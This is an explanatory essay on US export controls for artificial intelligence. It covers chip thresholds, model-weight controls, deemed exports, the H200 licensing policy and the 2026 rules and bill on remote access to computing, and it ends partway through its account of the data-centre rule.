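# AI export controls on technology, on access and on people

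## What an export control can act on

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to send certain things out of a country. States have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules are meant to stop a rival's armed forces from building on the exporting country's products while letting ordinary trade continue. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls. In October 2022 it extended them, for military reasons, to the chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal commentary on the rules, describes them as a way to counter China's acquisition of chips and supercomputer items that could help modernise its forces.

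A shipment of chips is about the easiest thing for an export control to restrict. Much of what matters in AI is not physically shipped, so the debate over AI controls is largely about what else the law should try to stop.

### Five things to control

Export controls have traditionally targeted physical objects, such as chips. A chip is in only one place at a time, the seller no longer has it after the buyer receives it, and a customs officer can inspect it. Export lawyers use the word "item" for anything the law can list and license, and physical objects are the items the law handles best.

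Information is harder to control than physical goods because the seller keeps a copy, the buyer can make more, and nobody can recall them. Export law uses "technology" narrowly to mean the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as designs, process recipes and instructions. It controls software in much the same way, and it can also control model weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the surrounding code, make an AI model run.

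A control can also depend on the use or the user. An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item is for, or whom it is for, rather than where it is going. The same chip might need no licence for a hospital but require one for a missile laboratory across the street. Much then depends on what the seller knows. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a client note from the law firm Jones Day, points out that US law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A seller who chooses not to ask is therefore taking a risk.

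Remote access means using chips or a model over a network without taking possession of either. The customer sends data and instructions and gets results back, while the machine stays where it is. This looks more like a service than a sale, and the regulations deal mainly with things that people ship, transmit or show. The distinction between access and the item itself was already a little unclear, though, because the regulations classify a software licence key with the software or hardware it unlocks.

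A state can also control people's work or movement. It can forbid its citizens to work for certain foreign employers, restrict their travel, or keep certain information from foreign staff within its borders. These controls aim to limit the spread of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey.

### One company, five transactions

Suppose that a private company in Chengdu trains language models, and that it appears on no government's blacklist.

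If a company headquartered in China tries to buy several thousand H200s, advanced AI chips from the American designer Nvidia, the sale needs a licence. This is a control on an object, but it also depends on who the buyer is. It covers any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. The company therefore can't avoid the requirement by taking delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore. That has been the law since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes, though some in the industry may have assumed otherwise. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a reminder on Sunday 31 May 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, call a rare weekend release.

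Next the company wants model weights. If a developer has posted them for anyone to download, no American export control blocks the download, because the regulations exclude published technology and software. But a US developer who sends a copy of closed weights to Chengdu is exporting information. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced that same month that it would rescind the rule, and did so in November 2026. The licence requirement for weights presumably ended with it. Controls on the recipient or the intended use can still apply to a transfer of closed weights, but the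 company's main obstacle is probably that the owners of the best closed models do not hand out copies.

A company in Chengdu might instead rent chips by the hour from a data centre in Malaysia. For years, no export control would have applied. BIS had advised that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice to show how far the bureau has since moved. An end-use control now requires a licence for chips in a data centre if the centre supplies a Chinese-headquartered company with computing power above a set threshold.

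Querying somebody else's model involves the least contact with the technology. The company pays a US developer, sends a question and receives text, but no weights or code. Under BIS's old reasoning about computing services, this needs no license unless the text itself contains controlled technology. However, the November 2026 rule, as Jones Day read it, also covers remote access to chips used to train or supply models for such a customer. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company, as it did in June 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

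Finally, the company offers a job to an engineer at an American laboratory. Taking the job is not an export, but if she emails design files ahead of her or explains a controlled process at a whiteboard in Chengdu, she is exporting technology and needs whatever licence the documents would have needed. She may take her general skill with her. The rule used to be stricter on paper. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release of technology, but the definitions that BIS rewrote in 2016 no longer contain the phrase. If she is a US citizen and the job is in advanced chipmaking, her work itself is controlled, because the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 limit what US persons may do for Chinese chip factories. That restriction is not aimed at training language models.

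### The American machinery

Congress authorized these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A lawyer reviewing a transaction first asks whether the item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything inside the United States is subject to the regulations, and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made goods are also subject to them if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value for most destinations, or more than 10 per cent for a few. For certain sensitive items, any amount of controlled US content is enough.

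The most important layer for AI is the foreign-direct-product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to some goods that contain no American parts. A chip made in a foreign factory is subject to the EAR, even if it never enters the United States, when the chip is of a listed kind and an essential machine in the factory is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential. The US government can therefore require a licence for a chip that a foreign factory makes and a foreign company ships.

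An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. To find out whether it needs one, a lawyer checks the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The letter in the code gives the type of item, with D for software and E for technology. BIS listed model weights under 4E091, and so treated them as technology. A chip's place on the list depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore has a TPP of 8,000. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and can usually be exported without a licence unless the destination, the user or the use is restricted.

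An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a published review policy. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review, and it can matter more than the list of controlled items. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence but now had a chance of getting one, on conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may reach no more than half of the shipments to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. With the screening requirement, BIS was writing access controls into chip licences ten months before it had a general rule on them.

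Some controls apply to named parties. Exporters may need a licence to supply a company or institution on the Entity List even when they need none for other buyers in the same country. Until September 2025, these restrictions covered a subsidiary only if BIS had listed it too. That month, the "Affiliates Rule" extended them to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS then suspended the rule for a year after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). An is-informed letter is narrower still. BIS uses it to tell one company that specified exports need a licence, without changing the rule for anyone else.

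### When a conversation is an export

The regulations call a transfer of technology or software to somebody a "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current published definition, a foreign person's inspection of an item is a release if it reveals controlled technology or source code. An oral or written exchange of such material with a foreign person is also a release, whether in the United States or abroad. A factory tour can therefore be a release, but only if the visitor could learn something controlled from what is on view. Giving someone a password, knowing it will open controlled files, requires the same authorisation as giving them the files.

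A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has left the United States. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, does not count as a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee.

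The regulations assign a person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen last year therefore counts as Canadian, while one born in Toronto who has since taken permanent residence in China counts as Chinese. The rule stops applying to either of them if they become a permanent resident of the United States. In doubtful cases, the Bureau of Industry and Security will look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The separate American rules on arms are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they treat a release as going to every country in which the person holds or has ever held citizenship, so the Shanghai-born Canadian counts as Chinese as well.

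An employer needs a licence for a deemed export, which is the release of technology to a foreign national within the United States, only if sending the same technology to that person's country would require one. A particular control can also exempt deemed exports. Still, an employer in Texas may need a licence to share technology with a Chinese employee but not with a French colleague in the same meeting.

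The same logic applies to US technology abroad, where a release to an employee from a third country is a "deemed reexport". A foreign firm with permission to hold the technology may share it with a permanent employee if, among other safeguards, it screens that person for substantive contacts with the arms-embargoed countries. Such contacts create a presumption of risk, but nationality alone does not bar the employee.

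### What the law leaves free

Two exclusions keep most science outside export controls. Technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a website. A manuscript counts as published as soon as its author submits it with the intention of publishing, so an American can send a draft to a Chinese co-author or referee without a licence. Certain encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do files that let a machine tool make gun parts.

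The other exclusion covers fundamental research: research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Whatever arises during such research is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. This covers discussions in the laboratory as well as the eventual paper. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks the draft for its own secrets or delays it briefly to secure a patent. But controlled technology brought into the project remains controlled, and a result becomes subject to the regulations if someone decides to keep it proprietary.

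Regardless of its military value, an AI company's new training method is exempt from export law while its inventors intend to publish it, and becomes subject to the regulations when they decide to keep it as a trade secret.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking for China.
- October 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revises the chip thresholds and widens the range of countries, to stop resale to China.
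- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) bring more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under US law.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, on chips worldwide and on closed weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: the Affiliates Rule takes effect; BIS suspends it in November.
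- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow H200 sales to China.
- 13 January 2026: BIS opens H200-class chips to case-by-case licensing.
- 31 May 2026: BIS restates that the chip controls cover Chinese-headquartered firms abroad.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect, by the account in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the Diffusion Rule formally ends.

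In 2026, BIS made it easier to ship a powerful chip to China and harder to rent one to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia. Some governments go further and restrict where their researchers may travel or work. Should export controls focus less on objects and more on access and people?

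## The case for ring-fencing chips and code

People who favour ring-fencing would limit export controls to objects. They think a government should pick a few technologies that could make a serious difference to a rival's armed forces, guard those strictly, and leave the rest alone, including ordinary trade, published research and scientists who move between countries. The 2018 Act behind the American controls takes a similar approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that Congress wanted controls to concentrate on "core technologies" capable of posing a serious threat to national security.

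The main argument for this view is about enforcement. A licence requirement works only if officials can find, stop and count what it covers. They can do this fairly well with chips, but mostly not with ideas or people. Some who hold this view also value open science for its own sake.

### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument in detail. The paper covers AI governance in general and uses export controls as one example. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and they disagreed about which policies were desirable.

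The case begins with the claim that computing power, or "compute", matters enough to control. Since 2010 the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months. Basic measures of a model's performance also improve smoothly as developers use more compute and data and build larger models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The claim has limits, because some specialised models could be dangerous on modest hardware and better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

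The rest of the argument is that chips have four properties that suit a regulator.

**Detectability.** Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, and they use a great deal of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The building needs permits and a power connection, and it is visible in satellite images. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, and a determined state might build underground.

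**Excludability.** Unlike the holder of a file, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also can't use the same chip capacity at the same moment, though they can use the same file.

**Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and test their speed and memory. A rule can therefore state exactly where it begins to apply.

**Concentration.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines TSMC needs, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when the paper appeared. New suppliers can't enter quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

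Concentrated supply is probably the most important property for an export control, because it lets a few governments together cut off most of the supply. It is also the property that the controls are most likely to erode, since a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling" among the risks.

If all this is right, chips are the easiest part of AI to control, but controlling them may not be enough. A rival would lose less than the argument suggests if it were short of something else or found a way to manage with fewer chips. Whether chip controls have slowed China is a separate and contested question.

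### Data, algorithms, people and models

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
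| People | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained models | Low | Medium | Low | High |

People are the hardest to measure. An official can write a rule for chips above a certain speed, but no comparable number exists for an engineer. Citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. Sastry and colleagues also think that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do to control talent, though they note that states already subsidise education and grant or refuse visas.

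The medium rating for the excludability of trained models covers both weights that a company keeps on a guarded server, which almost nobody else can get, and weights it has posted online for anyone to download. Source code also stays private only until its owner publishes it. A supporter of ring-fencing can therefore accept some control on code and weights, but only on those the owner still keeps secret.

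### Small yard, high fence

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made "small yard, high fence" the slogan for this approach in 2022. The yard is the set of technologies the government guards, and the height of the fence is how strictly it guards them. According to the consultant Paul Triolo in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Sullivan also said in speeches that autumn that the United States should seek as large a lead over China as possible in key technologies. This replaced a "sliding scale", under which it could sell China older generations of technology as long as it stayed ahead. Sullivan also described advanced computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, a list that Triolo points out is too broad for a small yard.

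Seeking the largest possible lead causes a similar difficulty, because a government can always find another component or machine whose loss would set its rival back a little further. A control list has a natural end if the aim is to deny the rival one particular capability, such as the computing needed to design a warhead.

### Where the line falls on a chip

A strict control needs a precise boundary. BIS defines this boundary for AI chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

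The upper group of controlled chips includes any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. The lower group includes chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, along with some slower, fairly dense chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5 and belongs to the lower group. If the designer fits the same performance into 600 square millimetres, the density rises to about 6.7 and the chip moves to the upper group.

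The density test makes it harder to get round the limit on total performance. Without it, a company could sell many small, efficient chips, each just below the limit, and the buyer could wire them together.

Chip designers do tailor their products to the limits. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply, and BIS changed the thresholds a year later. Nvidia then produced another version, the H20, which proved very good at inference (running a model after training). In April 2025 the Trump administration used is-informed letters to require licences for that chip too, which made this the third version of the limits in two and a half years.

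### The H200 rule

When BIS moved H200-class chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it added a second boundary above the first. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet. The H200 is well above the first boundary, at about 16,000 TPP. TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s, which gives that figure.

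To qualify for the gentler review, the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. Besides the screening of the buyer's own customers and the cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the American total, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the following:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no stake in the deal, must check every shipment, though it may test a sample.
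- The chips must not serve a military or weapons purpose, and the exporter must list any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on weights trained on them to a user whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The cap is measured in computing power and counts everything sold since the product's launch, so every H200 an American company has bought increases the number that China may receive. According to the rule's summary, the new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia can't qualify by designing a new chip just under the 21,000 threshold.

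The relaxation applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A sale from a third country, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere, still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. As of late February 2026 it had approved no exports, according to Triolo, who doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies disclose their customers.

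The new rule also fits poorly with the reasons BIS gave for the original controls. BIS had held since 2022 that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips. The 2026 conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much looser aim. If a chip was dangerous in small numbers, the release of a better one does not make it harmless, so BIS either overstated the danger before or is now willing to accept more of it.

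### Weights and the open-model exemption

Model weights lack most of the properties that make chips easy to control, but in January 2025 BIS tried to require export licenses for them too. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes this attempt, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, as the first export control on weights.

BIS argued that weights are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and competitors can work out much of the supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. A rival that could get neither the weights nor the chips would be unable to obtain or build such a model, so BIS saw the two controls as supporting each other. For the same reason, the rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad on controlled chips.

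The control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two are correlated and developers set a compute budget before they start training. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. BIS thought a control on models below the threshold would be useless because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered such models too. For models covered by the control, it would presume denial of license applications for most destinations outside a group of close allies. It reasoned that a single leak could be permanent because a thief could make unlimited copies.

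The rule left a good deal free:

- **Open weights.** Published weights needed no licence. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being.
- **Weaker closed models.** A closed model needed no licence if it was less capable than the best open one. Nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download, so the control would retreat as open models improved.
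- **Employees.** AI companies based in the United States or an allied country could let foreign employees work with controlled weights without a deemed-export licence.
- **Use of the models.** The rule put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface.

This is about as close as American law has come to pure ring-fencing. BIS would have strictly controlled the file without restricting the people who made or used it.

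The Trump administration dropped the whole Diffusion Rule just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, noting that nobody had ever enforced it. Some limits on transferring weights remain in other rules, such as the condition on H200 licences.

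There is no record of how well a control on weights works. Repealing the Diffusion Rule has probably done little harm so far, because the owners of the best closed models have strong commercial reasons not to give them away. Theft is the more serious danger, and a licence requirement does not stop it. The rule might still have helped a little, since it set security requirements for storing weights abroad.

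### Can the government license the publication of code?

Open weights raise a harder problem, because requiring a licence to publish them restricts speech. The United States has faced this problem before with encryption. Sastry and colleagues cite the government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, as a warning to anyone who wants to control algorithms. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software and counted posting source code on the internet as an export, and two academics challenged the rules in court.

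Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in California when he set out to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel sided with him. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas, so requiring Bernstein to get a licence before publishing was a "prior restraint", a form of advance censorship that the First Amendment to the US Constitution rarely permits. But the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final decision on the question.

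Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code without a licence, but might need one for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court.

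Neither case finally struck down an export control, so these precedents are weaker than people often suppose. They do suggest that a rule requiring AI researchers to get permission before publishing source code would face a serious challenge. The outcome for weights is less certain. The judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code and learn from it, but nobody reads billions of model weights for the ideas in them. A court might also see little speech in a company's private transfer of closed weights to one customer. BIS exempted published weights, and so avoided having to test the question in court.

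### Has the yard stayed small?

Triolo's main complaint is that the controls keep expanding, and there is plenty of evidence for this. BIS has widened the chip controls several times since October 2022, and by November 2026 exporters needed licences to ship these chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. The Diffusion Rule would have gone further still, but BIS repealed it in a rule that also added five countries to the chip list and introduced the control on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

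Triolo thinks much of this has done more harm than good. He cites a 2024 New York Fed study, which found that the controls imposed significant costs on the American companies whose technology they were meant to protect. China responded with controls of its own, including an April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earth elements and for magnets of the kind used in American missile guidance systems. Triolo also says nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. He is a partner in a consultancy and takes industry's side on most of these questions, but the costs he describes are real.

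Supporters of ring-fencing can reply that the controls have expanded more in reach than in the range of technologies they cover. Adding countries or data centres closes routes to chips that were already controlled, and BIS has pointed to public reports of Chinese companies buying such chips through foreign subsidiaries. High-bandwidth memory is part of an AI chip, so controlling it is a modest step.

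That reply supports controls on the chips, but it is weaker for ordinary memory, which the October 2022 rules also covered. BIS put YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List partly because it might divert memory chips to Huawei, whose consumer devices use them. Triolo finds the military case for this very weak. A deeper problem is that Sullivan's doctrine has no test for when something should leave the list, and pursuing the largest possible lead discourages anyone from creating one.

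I think the objection therefore succeeds against Sullivan's version of ring-fencing. A stricter version could meet it by requiring officials to name the military use that justifies restricting each item, and to drop the item when they can no longer name one.

### What happens when a threshold gets old?

Even a short list can go out of date. In October 2022 BIS set its threshold for advanced logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation of manufacturing, when the leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer technology). Triolo says Chinese chipmakers have since passed all the limits BIS set that year. He would move the threshold to 3 or 2 nanometres, and for AI chips to Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or the later Feynman generation. Under his proposal, BIS would review its thresholds regularly and a standing panel of technical experts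 would advise on changes.

Whether the threshold should rise as the best chips improve depends on the control's purpose. It should rise if the United States only wants to stay ahead. If the United States wants to deny China the computing needed for a particular weapon, the threshold should stay where it is, because a computer that could do the job in 2022 can still do it today. Triolo's proposal assumes the first purpose, but BIS justified the original controls largely by the second.

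Under either purpose, a control does little good once the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. The availability of equivalents seems a better reason to retire a threshold than the age of the technology, and BIS already takes it into account in places. BIS declined to control the weights of models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations partly because foreign developers offered comparable models. Under one of its end-use controls, it also reviews applications case by case when an equivalent foreign product is outside the licence requirement.

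BIS can also tie a limit to something that changes over time, as it did with the best open model in the Diffusion Rule and with American sales in the H200 rule. BIS then doesn't have to rewrite the number, but companies have a harder time predicting the limit. Somebody also has to decide which open model is best, and different benchmarks can rank models differently.

As hardware improves, a fixed limit on chip performance covers more and more ordinary products. A fixed limit on training operations has the opposite problem, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, and some of those models then fall under the limit.

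## The case for controlling remote access to computing power

BIS's chip controls, however carefully drawn, restrict only who may take delivery. A company that wants to train a language model can rent the chips instead and download the finished weights. If a Chinese company may not buy ten thousand chips but may rent them in Malaysia, the control on shipments is little more than an inconvenience. Representative Bill Huizenga made this argument in the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either".

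Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Customers often reserve the capacity for five to seven years.

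The case for remote access controls is strongest for commercial training. A weapons laboratory would probably not upload its designs to a foreign company's machines, so the shipment controls still partly restrict the military uses that worried BIS in 2022. But a company that trains a model in Malaysia can send the weights to China over the same network, and China's armed forces can then use them as easily as anyone else.

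### How much computing does China rent?

The most quoted estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the institute thinks remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study, gives the amounts behind those shares. In 2026 China rents the equivalent of about 1 million H100s out of a total of 4.6 million, and in 2027 it would rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million. The 2026 share works out to about 22 per cent, slightly less than a quarter.

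The institute's totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud computing. A good part of these totals is inferred, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies seldom name their customers.

Other estimates differ. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. In April the newsletter had put it above a third. If one counts only the computing China can use to train the most advanced models, the November share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

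*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, says renting could raise China's AI computing by at least 60 per cent in 2026. The brief relies on King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which calculates what China would gain from even a modest share of American cloud capacity. The 60 per cent represents 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, less than the Institute for Progress assumes. The percentage is high because IAPS thinks China has far fewer chips of its own. Its figures imply that China would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting, against 3.6 million in the Institute for Progress's estimate. The three estimates of rented computing are within a factor of two of each other, and most of the disagreement is about how much computing China has without renting.

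The location of the rented chips is better documented. ChinaTalk used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, and found that about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three places. All three are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. However, ChinaTalk describes the tenants only as "likely Chinese".

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much computing power as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for such chips even outside China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Without licences, the companies' main legal way to use the chips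 was to rent them.

### Why renting was legal

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control an item's export, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. When a company in Chengdu remotely rents a chip in Johor, the chip is not exported, re-exported or transferred.

BIS had held this view of cloud computing since well before the Act. IAPS traces it to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau told companies how it interpreted its regulations. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes how an industry grew up on this interpretation, with operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East lawfully buying advanced chips and renting them to customers in countries that could not import them.

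Some export rules already applied to rented computing power. Freshfields points out that a customer who reads controlled technology on a remote machine may still be receiving an export, and that Americans who support certain foreign activities may need a licence. In May 2025 BIS went a little further with a policy statement, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, on suppliers of data centres that train models for Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS told those suppliers to treat the arrangement as a "red flag", a sign that the chips might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller who sees a red flag must make inquiries, but this did not stop ByteDance from renting chips to train a commercial model.

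### A bill to add remote access to the Act

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would add "remote access" to the things the statute lets the president control. It defines the term as a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location than the item's. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would not prohibit anything by itself, because BIS would still have to write rules on which items and users need a licence.

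The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Some members may have thought the bill was narrower than it is. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it concerned foreign persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text printed in the same day's Congressional Record lists no countries and refers only to "a foreign person".

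The Senate version, S. 3519, does have such a list. It also covers only one kind of service, "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents bare machines and installs its own software. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could train the same model through "platform as a service", in which the cloud company also runs the training software and the customer supplies data and settings. It asks the Senate to cover this too. The House text seems to cover even finished software that people use online, and so perhaps AI models.

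An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. In July 2026 Freshfields thought the new one had a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-November it had not, and its sponsors will have to start again if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### The data-centre rule, step by step

In November 2026 BIS went ahead without the statute. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

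Suppose an American manufacturer wants to ship servers full of H100s to a data centre in Osaka. Japan is not on the list of countries for which these chips need an export licence, so before November the manufacturer only had to make sure the buyer was acceptable. Now it must also find out who the data centre serves.

The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. Country Group D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The manufacturer can't avoid the requirement by having a foreign company build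 the chips into a foreign server, even if the chips make up only a small share of the server's value.

BIS counts capacity across "linked data centres", separate sites that share work and operate as one pool, so an operator cannot lower a tenant's count by splitting its chips between linked sites in Osaka and Kobe. It is less clear whether BIS adds together the capacity of several small Chinese tenants. Katten advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group, while WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that "companies" receive.

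The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer, such as a Singaporean company, that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or that supplies one with models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS bases this on the words "for an entity", and the manufacturer must investigate if it has reason to know of such an arrangement.

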